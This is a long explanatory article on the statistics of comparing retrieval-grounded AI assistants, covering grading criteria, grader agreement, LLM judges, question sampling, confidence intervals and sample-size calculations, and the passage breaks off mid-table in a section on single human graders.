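# Comparing retrieval-grounded assistants: how many questions to ask, how far to trust one human grader, and when a language model can grade instead

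## What a comparison of two assistants measures, and where error enters

A retrieval-grounded assistant answers questions by searching a collection of documents and having a language model write an answer from the results. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of AI tools for legal research, illustrates it with the question of what year the US Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*. A language model on its own answers from what it retained in training, and for a more obscure case it may give a plausible but wrong year. A retrieval-grounded assistant first looks the case up in a legal database, then adds the record to the model's prompt alongside the question, so that the model can consult it when answering.

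To choose between two retrieval-grounded assistants, or to decide whether a new version beats the old one, people usually put the same set of questions to both. A person or another language model scores each answer, and the assistant with the higher average score wins. Error can enter at every step. The questions may not resemble the ones users ask, the same assistant may answer differently on a second run, and the grader may misread a passage. The two averages can also differ by several points through luck alone, and evaluators often don't check for this. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

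### What the grade is a grade of

Graders usually score correctness, support or completeness, and an answer can do well on one and badly on another.

An answer is correct if it is true and addresses the question. It is supported, or grounded, if the cited or retrieved text backs its claims. Suppose a lawyer asks whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. One hypothetical answer in *Hallucination-Free?* is that it does, with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*. That answer is correct, since *Obergefell v. Hodges* recognized the right in 2015, but it is unsupported because *Miranda* is about police questioning.

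Conversely, an answer can be wrong even when the cited source contains the text it relies on. In one real exchange from the same study, a legal tool cited a genuine case that was still good law, but its answer relied on that case's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, an older decision that the Supreme Court had since overturned.

How often an answer's correctness and its support in the evidence differ depends on the system and the questions. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) evaluates 16,800 answers to questions about retail data. A separate judge checked every claim against the retrieved evidence without seeing the reference answer. Only 0.9% of the answers were correct but unsupported, while 24.7% were supported but incorrect. Grading on support alone would have given a pass rate of 66.7%, compared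 with 42.9% for grading on correctness.

Lack of support is also different from contradiction. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) distinguishes claims that the retrieved passages refute from ungrounded claims, which may still be true. A grader who can only mark pass or fail has to fail both.

Even with a settled definition of support, an answer's score depends on whether it is averaged over citations or sentences. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running evaluation exercise that the US standards agency NIST supports, has a track for RAG systems. Its assessors grade each sentence against its first cited passage as fully supported (1 point), partly supported (half a point) or not supported (0). *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a three-sentence answer in which one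 citation fully supports its sentence, another partly supports its sentence, and the remaining sentence has no citation. Averaging over the citations gives 1.5/2 = 0.75, while averaging over the sentences gives 1.5/3 = 0.5. The choice can change which system scores higher. In the paper's results, one system scored 0.698 over citations and 0.445 over sentences, while another scored 0.646 on both.

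Completeness measures how much of the expected content an answer includes. TREC scores it with nuggets, which are single facts, each marked as vital or merely useful. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) count the share of vital nuggets that an answer contains in full. In their sample question on the social impact of sport, the answer fully covers one of the three vital nuggets shown and partly covers the other two, so it scores one third on those nuggets.

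A score such as "75% correct" means little without the grading rule. Studies that do not score completeness separately must still decide how to grade an incomplete answer, and *Hallucination-Free?* counts one as correct if everything in it is accurate. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), experts gave a whole response zero for any factual error and scored its coverage of "must-have" statements on a separate scale.

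### Reliability and validity

A comparison of two assistants is reliable if repeating it would give the same result, and valid if the result tracks what users need. Problems with reliability and validity need different remedies. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, take this distinction from measurement theory in the social sciences and tie it to two kinds of error. Random error, which scatters repeated measurements, reduces reliability, while systematic error, which pushes every measurement the same way, reduces validity.

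If a team grades only whether the documents support each answer, and its graders would give the same marks again next month, the comparison is reliable. But if the document collection is full of superseded policies, the winner may be the assistant that repeats them most faithfully. Adding questions and graders reduces random error, but it leaves this kind of error unchanged and puts a narrower error bar around the biased result.

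Validity is harder to quantify, which may be why people skip it. Bean and colleagues define construct validity as how well a benchmark score supports a claim about what the benchmark is meant to measure. Of the articles they reviewed, 53.4% offered any evidence of it.

### Forty questions, one grader

Take two assistants, A and B. Both answer the same 40 questions, and one person marks each of the 80 answers right or wrong.

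| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 22 | 8 | 30 |
| A wrong | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 26 | 14 | 40 |

A gets 30 of 40, or 75%. B gets 26 of 40, or 65%. A leads by ten points.

Because both assistants were asked the same questions, comparing their scores question by question is more informative than comparing their two percentages. Subtracting B's score from A's on each question gives a paired difference of +1 on 8 questions, −1 on 4 and 0 on the remaining 28. The average is 4/40, the same ten-point gap, but the scores differ on only twelve questions, and chance could easily produce an 8-to-4 split.

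There are three reasons to doubt that A is really better.

- **Other questions.** Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population that nobody sees. What the team wants to know is how A and B compare over that population, and another draw of 40 might have contained more of what B is good at.
- **Another grader.** If a second person failed four of A's thirty right answers and changed nothing else, the assistants would tie. That is four grades out of 80.
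- **An automated grader.** A team that finds 40 questions too few may want 400, and may not want to pay a person to mark 800 answers. It can prompt a language model to do the marking instead (an LLM judge). The judge will make mistakes too, and probably different ones.

### Measuring agreement

The obvious way to check a grader is to have someone else mark the same answers and count how often the two agree. Suppose a second grader marks A's 40 answers and, like the first, passes 30. Both graders pass 26 answers, both fail 6, and they disagree on the other 8, so percent agreement is 32/40, or 80%. A scores 75% with either grader, so the averages don't show that the graders disagree on a fifth of the answers.

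Is 80% good? Two graders who passed three quarters of the answers without reading them would also agree quite often. Cohen's kappa subtracts that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the graders would agree if each independently marked answers "pass" at random 75% of the time. Both would mark "pass" with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 and both would mark "fail" with probability 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, so they would agree by chance 62.5% of the time. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.175/0.375, or about 0.47. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

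Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, suggest reading kappa through disagreement, which is often more intuitive. By chance, the graders of A would disagree on 37.5% of answers. They actually disagree on 20%, so they avoid a little under half of the disagreement expected by chance. In the paper's example, two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal and agree on 85% of them, for a kappa of 0.69. Their raw agreement is only five points higher than that of the graders of A, but their kappa is much higher. Much of the difference comes from the mix of cases. The obstetricians called 30% and 45% of the traces abnormal, which is closer to an even split, so they would agree less often by chance (52%).

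This dependence on the mix can be extreme. If two graders each pass 90% of answers and agree on 80%, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is slightly negative, at −0.11. Each grader fails 10% of the answers, but they never fail the same one. When most answers are good, percent agreement mainly measures how often both graders pass the easy answers.

Vanbelle and colleagues list three definitions of kappa in common use, which differ in how they calculate chance agreement. If we model chance as a fair coin instead of a weighted one, chance agreement for two categories is always 50%, and kappa for the graders of A is 0.60 instead of 0.47. From here on, "kappa" means Cohen's kappa, which weights each grader's coin by that grader's own pass rate.

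Kappa measures agreement on single answers. Someone choosing an assistant cares about the ranking of whole systems, and the usual statistic for comparing two rankings is Kendall's tau. Two grading methods agree on a pair of assistants if they put the pair in the same order. With no ties, tau is the number of pairs they agree on minus the number they disagree on, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from −1, a complete reversal, to 1, the same order throughout. Four assistants make six pairs, so if two methods disagree about one pair, tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

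Answer-level and system-level agreement can differ widely in the same data. Thakur and colleagues had people and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, grade support for 45 submissions to the TREC track. When the people worked from scratch, they and GPT-4o gave the same grade to 56% of sentence–citation pairs, yet tau between the two rankings of systems was above 0.79. This can happen because errors that affect all systems alike mostly don't change how they rank.

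A tau of 0.79 still offers only limited reassurance about A and B. Ignoring ties, about one pair of systems in ten appears in opposite order in the two rankings, and pairs with close scores are the most likely to swap. The 45 systems also include some very weak ones that any method would put at the bottom, which raises tau. With only two assistants, there is one pair, so tau can only be 1 or −1.

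### What a fallible grader does to the gap

Kappa measures how well graders agree with each other, and graders who miss the same errors will still agree. Measuring how often a grader is wrong requires a reference grade that is treated as the truth, such as one a panel agrees on after discussion. Sensitivity is the share of answers with a good reference grade that the grader passes, and specificity is the share with a bad reference grade that the grader fails.

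Human graders fall short on both sensitivity and specificity. Thakur and colleagues rechecked a sample of disputed grades and found an answer sentence saying that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The cited passage gave those ages, but the assessor had marked the sentence "no support", which is a failure of sensitivity. Another assessor gave "full support" to a sentence about Harry Styles whose cited passage contained nothing about him, which is a failure of specificity. Thakur and colleagues suspect that assessors sometimes rely on what they already know about a topic.

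An assistant's observed pass rate is made up of good answers that the grader passes and bad answers that the grader passes by mistake:

observed pass rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

The same equation holds for human and machine graders. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, illustrate it with a judge whose sensitivity is 0.9 and whose specificity is 0.7. Suppose that A's true rate is 75% and B's is 65%. For A the judge reports 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75, which is correct because the good answers it fails and the bad answers it passes cancel out. For B it reports 0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.69, which is four points too high because B has more bad answers that the judge can pass by mistake. On average, this judge overestimates any assistant whose true rate is below 75% and underestimates any assistant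 whose true rate is above it.

So a true gap of ten points has become an observed gap of six. To see why, write the equation once for each assistant and subtract. The term 1 − specificity appears in both lines and drops out, which leaves

observed gap = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true gap

The factor in brackets is Youden's J, here 0.9 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.6. A perfect grader has a J of 1. A grader who passes everything has a sensitivity of 1, a specificity of 0 and a J of 0, and under that grader all assistants score 100%. As long as J is above zero and the error rates are the same for both assistants, the better assistant stays ahead on average. But its measured lead shrinks, while the random variation from the choice of questions stays about the same, so the lead is harder to tell from noise.

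Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue from this result that graders should be chosen by J rather than by plain accuracy or kappa, which both change with the mix of good and bad cases. They describe two automated judges looking for policy violations in a set where 8.3% of cases were real violations. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless cases, while the second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second is more accurate overall, 90% against 85%, because nearly everything in the set was harmless. But J is 0.61 for the first judge and 0.49 for the second, so a true ten-point difference between two assistants would appear as 6.1 points under the first judge and only 4.9 under the second, despite its higher accuracy.

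All of this assumes that the grader has the same error rates on both assistants. Collot and colleagues list this assumption among their limitations, because language models can favour answers from themselves or closely related models. A human grader who likes long, confident answers could similarly underrate a terse assistant. When the error rates differ, the term 1 − specificity no longer cancels, and the comparison can hide a true lead, show a false one or reverse the order. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports a real comparison of two models in which an analysis that assumed shared error rates put the wrong one ahead, with a confidence interval that made the result look conclusive.

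## Choosing the questions and deciding how many

If the questions are a random draw from a larger population, as Miller assumes, then choosing them also means choosing that population. A comparison on questions that lawyers wrote supports conclusions about lawyers' questions, but may support few about the questions their clients type. Most question sets come from users, from experts, or from a language model that reads the documents and writes questions about them.

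### Where the questions come from

In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) compared real and generated questions for a student chatbot at the Warsaw University of Technology. The chatbot had no users yet, so Kucia and Gawlik asked students what they had recently needed to know about their studies and collected 322 different questions from 89 students. The researchers also used NotebookLM, Google's tool for working with uploaded documents, to generate 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and files.

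| | Generated | Students' |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,851 | 322 |
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| Pages or files that answer them | 165 | 53 |
| Share that the most-used source answers | 5.5% | 25.3% |
| No single source answers the question | 0% | 49% |

The students' figures for sources cover only the 165 questions that had a source. A typical student question was "Session end date?", which a generator working through the documents one by one is unlikely to write.

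The choice of questions affected which system looked best. Kucia and Gawlik tested dense search, which matches questions to passages by meaning, and a hybrid that also matches exact keywords. On the generated questions, the hybrid put the right source among its top five results 89.6% of the time, against 84.9% for dense search in the same database. On the students' questions, the figures were 52.7% and 54.5%, and the hybrid took 1.7 times as long. A difference of three questions out of 165 doesn't show that dense search is better, but the hybrid no longer had an advantage to justify the extra time. More generated questions would not have revealed this. Kucia and Gawlik drew 1,000 random subsets of 165 generated questions each, and the hybrid scored at least 82.4% on every subset.

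A set of real questions has gaps too. Many are about the same few subjects, so a program that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages would have scored 54.5% on the students' questions, matching the best search method. A random sample of 322 questions also has a 38% chance of missing a subject that makes up 0.3% of traffic. Half of the students' questions had no source page, because they needed live data or personal details or were too vague. Dropping these questions is convenient, but then the team never learns whether its assistant admits that it can't answer.

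Experts can fill some of these gaps by writing questions about rare but serious cases and supplying reference answers that a grader can rely on. But they are expensive, and they know the terminology the documents use. *How Fine-Grained Should a RAG Benchmark Be?* (Fensore, Dhole and colleagues, 2026) measured how much shared terminology can affect search, using 1,000 questions generated with a framework called HieraRAG. About half the questions reused the source document's vocabulary and half paraphrased it. Mean average precision, which is high when search ranks the source document near the top, fell from 0.56 to 0.20 with the paraphrases. The search method matched only keywords, so other methods would probably lose less. Still, a set in which every question borrows the documents' terminology makes search look easier than it is.

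A generator can imitate some of the variety of real questions if its instructions specify it. *LiveRAG* (Carmel, Filice and colleagues, 2025) describes a question set from a 2025 competition in which all teams used the same document collection and language model. The set has 895 unique questions, drawn from two live sessions of 500 questions each. The sessions had 105 questions in common, which let the organisers check the automated grading by hand and compare scores across sessions. For each question, a tool called DataMorgana picked a random document and a random setting on each of eight scales, including the type of answer, the phrasing, the number of spelling mistakes and the expertise of the imagined user. A language model then wrote a question and a reference answer to match.

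These settings can produce short, misspelled questions, but they contain no information about how often real users ask about each subject. The choice of documents matters too. The LiveRAG pipeline removed documents that scored badly on criteria such as freshness or credibility. That is reasonable for a public benchmark, but a company's own collection is probably full of outdated and promotional documents, and the better assistant may be the one that copes with them. Sainju, Jarosz and colleagues (2026), in *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation*, generated 50 questions from the records of an X-ray research facility and kept a question only if search could find its source passage. This rule removes broken questions, but it also removes those on which search fails, the questions a buyer of a search-based assistant should worry about.

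Generated questions sometimes rank assistants correctly. Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, ranked the same assistants twice on each of four document collections, once with about 100 human questions and once with 100 generated ones. The rankings mostly agreed when the assistants differed in their search settings. Kendall's tau, averaged over the collections, was 0.84 on one word-overlap measure and 0.67 on another. The rankings often disagreed when the assistants differed in the language model that wrote the answers, and some of the taus were negative. One possible reason is that GPT-4o wrote the generated reference answers, which may favour models with a similar style. These figures are rough because each ranking contained only four or five assistants.

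Van Elburg and colleagues' result for search settings looks more encouraging than Kucia and Gawlik's, but the settings they compared were far apart, such as retrieving one passage against retrieving ten. Kucia and Gawlik compared two methods whose merits depend on how people word their questions, and wording is where generated questions are least realistic. A sensible compromise is to base the main comparison on real questions, even if there are few of them, and to use generated ones to find documents that an assistant handles badly. Averaging over both sets would give a score for an arbitrary mix of questions.

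LiveRAG also comes with a difficulty estimate for every question. Carmel and colleagues fitted a model from educational testing, item response theory, to the competitors' scores:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the skill of the system, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply success on that question depends on skill. A system whose skill equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The model puts both sessions on one scale, although different teams took part in each. The difficulty estimates closely follow the average score on each question (absolute correlation 0.97). The questions that were hard for the competitors were also hard for GPT-4.1 and several Llama models without retrieval.

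Difficulty estimates help a team split its questions into two equally hard sets, one for tuning the assistant and one for the final comparison. They also help the team leave out questions that every assistant gets right, since these don't help show whether A or B is better. But a team that picks only hard questions has changed the population of questions again, and A's lead on hard questions may differ from its lead on ordinary ones.

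### The error bar on a score and on a gap

The standard error of a score measures how much the score typically varies from one random draw of questions to another. For right-or-wrong marks with a pass rate p on n questions, it is

standard error of one score = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

In the running example, A got 30 of 40 questions right, so its standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 40), or 6.8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of its score, from 62% to 88%. B's standard error is 7.5 points, and its interval runs from 50% to 80%.

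If A and B had answered different questions, the standard error of the gap would be √(6.8² + 7.5²), or 10.2 points, and the interval would be the ten-point gap plus or minus 20. But they answered the same ones, so we can use the paired differences:

standard error of a paired gap = √((d − g²) / n)

Here g is the gap and d is the share of questions on which the two assistants get different marks. With d = 12/40 = 0.30 and g = 0.10, the standard error is √(0.29/40), or 8.5 points. The interval is now plus or minus 17 points, from B leading by 7 to A leading by 27.

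Pairing helps because some questions are hard for both assistants and some are easy for both, and that shared variation cancels when we subtract one assistant's marks from the other's. Although the correlation between A's marks and B's is only about 0.3, without pairing the team would have needed 57 questions to get the precision it got from 40. Pairing requires only keeping the marks for each question, which many published comparisons don't report.

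The exact McNemar test instead calculates how likely a split at least this uneven would be if neither assistant were better. It ignores the 28 questions on which both got the same mark. If the assistants were equally good, each would have an even chance of winning each of the other 12 questions, and the chance of A winning at least eight would be 794/4,096, or 19.4%. Doubling this to include equally uneven splits in B's favor gives a p-value of 0.39. To get below the usual threshold of 0.05, A would have had to win at least 10 of the 12.

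Much of current practice comes from Miller's paper, which recommends that evaluators report a standard error and the number of questions with every score, compare models through paired differences, adjust for questions that come in groups, and work out in advance how many questions they need. The statistics are much older, and *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) traces the same ideas through earlier research on testing search engines, where deciding how many topics to include is a familiar problem.

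### Questions that share a document

All of these formulas assume that the questions are independent draws, but generated sets often break this assumption. For most of their generated sets, van Elburg and colleagues picked 20 documents and wrote five questions about each. If an assistant garbles a document when it splits the text into passages, it may fail all five questions, and the team will have learned about only one fault.

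Suppose that the 40 questions in the running example came from eight documents, with five questions on each. Suppose also that A's eight wins all fall on two of the documents, four on each, and B's four wins all fall on a third. Perhaps A reads tables correctly, and two of the documents are mostly tables. The standard error that allows for this is

clustered standard error = (1/n) × √(sum of T² over all documents)

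T for a document is the sum, over its questions, of each question's paired difference minus the average paired difference, which is +0.1 here.

- Each of the two documents that A won has four differences of +1 and one of 0, so T = 4 − 0.5 = 3.5.
- For the document that B won, T = −4 − 0.5 = −4.5.
- On each of the other five documents the assistants never differ, so T = −0.5.

The squares add up to 2 × 12.25 + 20.25 + 5 × 0.25 = 46, and √46/40 is 0.17. The standard error is therefore 17 points instead of 8.5, and the 95% interval is plus or minus 33 points. The forty questions give about as much information as ten independent ones would. If the twelve differences had been scattered over the documents at random, the clustered standard error would usually have been close to the plain one.

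As a rule of thumb for planning, n questions with m on each document give about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1) × r) independent questions, where r is the correlation between paired differences on the same document. With five questions per document and a correlation of 0.3, 100 questions are equivalent to about 45 independent ones.

Effects of this size occur in real benchmarks. Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic models on reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. On DROP, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the plain one. DROP has 9,622 questions on 588 passages, so by this measure they gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent questions. On RACE-H, the ratio was 1.10.

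Whether questions form a cluster depends on how the team collected them. If users send questions one at a time and the team samples them at random, two questions about the academic calendar are still independent draws. The topic is popular, so another sample would contain about as many questions on it. But Kucia and Gawlik's 322 questions came from 89 students, an average of between three and four each. Questions from the same student are probably similar, so each student's questions form a cluster. Repeated runs of one question also form a cluster, as Indeed's *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026) explains.

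The simplest remedy is to write one question per document, if there are enough documents. DataMorgana comes close to this by sampling a document separately for each question.

### Why small sets need different intervals

The intervals above rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent draws roughly follows a bell curve even when the single draws do not. Forty questions may be too few for this to hold. The formula fails most clearly when an assistant gets 20 out of 20. It then gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, even though 20 correct answers don't prove that the assistant never makes mistakes.

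Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often intervals miss the true value on small question sets. A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time. To know the true values, they drew 100 pass rates at random between 0 and 1, then simulated 200 evaluations for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Even with 100 questions, the CLT intervals contained the true pass rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller sets did worse. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed marks, also fell short.

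A miss rate of 7.5% instead of 5% is tolerable. Many of the simulated pass rates were close to 0 or 1, where these intervals are least accurate, so a team whose assistants score around 70% should see a smaller error. But better intervals can be computed with a few lines of code.

- **The Wilson interval** pulls the estimate slightly towards 50%. It gives A 60% to 86%, where the CLT interval gave 62% to 88%, and it gives the perfect score of 20 out of 20 an interval from 84% to 100%.
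- **The Clopper–Pearson interval** uses exact binomial probabilities. It contains the true value at least 95% of the time at any size, but it is wider than it needs to be.
- **A Bayesian interval** starts from the assumption that every pass rate is equally likely and updates it with the marks. The result is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + the number right and 1 + the number wrong, and the interval is its middle 95%.

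Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval for a single score. For paired comparisons on small sets, every non-Bayesian interval they tried contained the true gap too rarely. Intervals for clustered questions had the same problem, even with clustered standard errors, and only a Bayesian model with a separate pass rate for each cluster worked at every set size. The interval of plus or minus 33 points from eight documents is therefore probably too narrow.

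The Bayesian methods had an advantage in these tests because their starting assumptions matched how the simulation produced the data. When Bowyer and colleagues changed the simulation to remove this match, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the CLT ones.

Bayesian methods can also give the probability that A is better, which is what most teams want to know. A simple version for paired marks considers only the questions on which the assistants differ, and starts by treating every value of A's true share of wins as equally likely. After 8 wins and 4 losses, the probability that A's true share is above one half is 87%. This is compatible with the p-value of 0.39 because the two numbers measure different things. If the team has to choose an assistant today and both cost the same, it should take A. If moving to A means six months of work, an 87% chance that A is better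 is weak grounds for moving, because the improvement may be tiny.

### How many questions are enough

The usual aim is 80% power: if A really is better by a certain amount, the comparison should have an 80% chance of giving a statistically significant result. For that, the true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Of these, 1.96 are needed to reach significance at the 5% level, and another 0.84 make sure that the observed gap clears that bar four times out of five. If we set g equal to 2.8 times the paired standard error and solve for n, we get

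n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − g²) / g²

When the assistants get different marks on 30% of the questions, detecting a 10-point gap between them takes about 230 questions (7.84 × 0.29 / 0.01). Detecting a gap half that size takes roughly four times as many.

| True gap | Questions for 80% power | Questions to put the better assistant ahead 80% of the time | Chance that 40 questions put the better assistant ahead |
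|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 230 | 21 | 88% |
| 5 points | 930 | 85 | 72% |
| 3 points | 2,600 | 240 | 64% |

The last two columns use a looser standard, requiring only that the better assistant come out ahead, whether or not the lead is significant. The last column counts a tie as half. By this standard, 40 questions will point to A 88% of the time if A really leads by 10 points, but they will give a significant result only about one time in five. The team will usually pick the right assistant but have no good way of knowing that it did, because a gap of this size also turns up often when the assistants are equally good.

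The gap to put into the formula is the smallest one that would change the decision, not the one the team hopes for or has just observed. If a three-point gain wouldn't justify switching, the team has no reason to ask 2,600 questions to detect it.

The other input, d, varies a lot. Two versions of one assistant may get different marks on only 10% of questions, in which case detecting a five-point gap takes about 310 questions instead of 930. A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of d. If marks differ on 12 of 40 pilot questions, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 45%, so detecting a five-point gap could take between about 560 and 1,400 questions.

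A larger pilot can predict the standard error well. Ning and colleagues used 96 questions to estimate how much the gap between two search strategies varied from question to question, then scaled the standard error by one over the square root of the number of questions. They predicted a standard error of 0.99 points for a new set of 446 questions and measured 1.03.

For a three-point gap, Miller gives a lower figure of 969 questions and concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. His example assumes fractional scores with no randomness in the answers, and such scores vary less than right-or-wrong marks. He also mistakenly takes the variance of the paired difference to be 1/9. His assumptions give 1/12, which lowers the figure to about 730 questions. Neither figure applies to a team that marks answers right or wrong. If its assistants differ on 30% of questions, that team needs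 the 2,600 questions given in the table.

These numbers all assume a perfect grader. With the judge from the previous section, whose Youden's J was 0.6, a true gap of 10 points would be measured as 6. If the marks still differ on 30% of questions, the team needs about 650 questions instead of 230.

### Subgroups and many assistants

After finding that A leads by ten points, people want to know which types of question it does better on, such as procedural questions or ones that need two documents. A claim about one type depends only on the questions of that type, so if the 40 questions divide evenly into four types, each claim rests on ten questions. Even if A lost none of the ten, it would have to win six for the exact test to give a p-value below 0.05. If the assistants differ on only three or four of the ten, no result can be significant.

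Large question sets can also leave few questions in each category. HieraRAG contains 5,872 questions, but Fensore and colleagues divided them among several experiments, several ways of classifying questions and up to eight categories for each. The fine categories whose scores they list have between 38 and 62 questions. With 50 questions in a category, the 95% interval on the gap between our two assistants would be plus or minus 15 points. FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics that Bowyer and colleagues cite, has around 300 problems in 23 categories, some of which have fewer than three problems.

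To find out how finely a benchmark should divide its questions, Fensore and colleagues measured how much the average score varied between categories, and took more variation as a sign that the categories were informative. When questions were divided by complexity, the standard deviation across categories rose from 0.007 with two categories to 0.053 with eight. Part of this increase may be noise, because averages over fewer questions vary more even when the categories are identical. If scores on single questions had a standard deviation of 0.2, averages over 50 questions would have a standard deviation of about 0.03 by chance alone. It can also be unclear which category a question belongs to. Two annotators checked the fine categories on 60 questions and reached a combined agreement of 28.6%, against 12.5% for random guessing.

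It is even harder to show that A's lead is *larger* on one type of question than on another, because the estimate of each lead has its own error. If the two types are equally common, detecting a ten-point difference between the leads takes over 900 questions in total, about four times as many as detecting a ten-point lead overall. Finding a significant lead on one type but not on the other does not establish that the leads differ. A team that cares about a subgroup should choose it in advance and collect enough questions for it.

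Comparing more assistants also raises the chance of a false alarm. Five equally good assistants make ten pairs. If each pair had its own test at the 5% level and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The tests overlap, because each assistant appears in four pairs, so the true figure is closer to 30%.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it from 0.05 to 0.005. At that threshold, detecting a ten-point gap takes about 390 questions instead of 230. Holm's method is never less sensitive than Bonferroni's. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next smallest with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Sainju and colleagues applied it to five versions of their assistant. The best version led the worst by 6.4 points on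 50 questions, but none of the ten pairs differed significantly, even before the correction. A team can also run fewer tests. If it only wants to know whether any of four new assistants beats its current one, it needs four comparisons instead of ten.

Even without a test, the winner's score tends to overstate its true pass rate. If five assistants that all have a true pass rate of 70% answer the same 40 questions, and their marks correlate about as much as A's and B's, the top score will average around 77% by luck alone. Testing the winner and the runner-up again on fresh questions removes this bias.

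### When a shortened benchmark keeps the ranking

If hundreds of questions are too expensive, a team could try to choose a few dozen especially informative ones. Many papers on shortened benchmarks attempt this. One method, Anchor Points, uses the results of many earlier models to group questions on which those models behaved alike, then keeps one representative question from each group.

Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, tested such methods on four benchmarks with published results for several hundred models. They used the results of up to 300 models to choose each subset, then tested it on other models. A subset passed for a given gap between two models if it ranked pairs that far apart in the same order as the full benchmark at least 80% of the time.

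With ten questions, Anchor Points could reliably rank models more than about four points apart on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions. By the looser standard in the table above, ten random questions would need a much larger gap between our two assistants, about 14 points. But no method could reliably rank models 3.5 points apart with ten questions, and for models two points apart the best method was right at most 65% of the time. Reliably ranking models that were close together often took 250 questions, and at that size a random sample did about as well as a selected one. The models being compared are usually close together. Among instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters, 25 questions were too few to rank 51% of the pairs reliably.

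Other papers report larger reductions by measuring something else. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cut a benchmark from 10,000 questions to about 50, and 95% of the models stayed within 5% of their original rank. In a table of 100 models, that allows a model to move five places. *Scales++* (2025) predicts full scores from 0.25% of the questions with an average error of 3.2 points, which is larger than many of the gaps people want to detect. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a model's score on whole benchmarks from its scores on a few others. Its predictions identify 72.4% of the models that are actually in the top tenth. These methods can help narrow a long list of candidates, but none is precise enough to choose between the last two.

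Most selection methods also need results from earlier models. They assume, as *Scales++* points out, that new models will fail on the same questions as old ones. *Scales++* avoids this assumption by choosing questions according to the mental skills they demand. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) relaxes the requirements by using results from earlier models that answered different questions. A team comparing two assistants on its own documents usually has no earlier results, let alone results from 300 assistants, so it should take a random sample, perhaps with a fixed number of questions from each important type.

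Running the assistants often takes much less work than grading them, so a team can collect answers to many questions and then decide which ones to grade. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2026) describes a method for this that uses only the models' responses and handles any number of candidates. *EffiEval* (2025) warns that picking the questions on which models differ most can bias the result. In the running example, A leads by 4 questions out of 40, or 10 percentage points. A team that graded and reported only the 12 questions on which the assistants differ would find a lead of 4 out of 12, or 33 points. The team can avoid this bias by skipping a question only when both answers mean the same thing, counting its paired difference as zero, and still dividing by all 40.

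## Scoring with one human grader

The question counts above assume that every mark is right. In the running example, one person marked all 80 answers, and some of those marks are probably wrong. How much these errors matter depends largely on whether they affect both assistants equally.

Some grading errors are random, as when a grader misreads a passage or presses the wrong key. Others push scores in one direction. Some graders are stricter than others, and a grader's strictness can drift during a long session. A grader can also favour one assistant because they like the style of its answers.

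### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Suppose A's true pass rate is 75% and B's is 65%. Putting different graders into the equation for observed pass rates gives these average scores:

| Grader | Passes good answers | Passes bad answers | A's score | B's score | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 75% | 65% | 10 points |
| Careless | 90% | 10% | 70% | 62% | 8 points |
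| Strict | 80% | 0% | 60% | 52% | 8 points |
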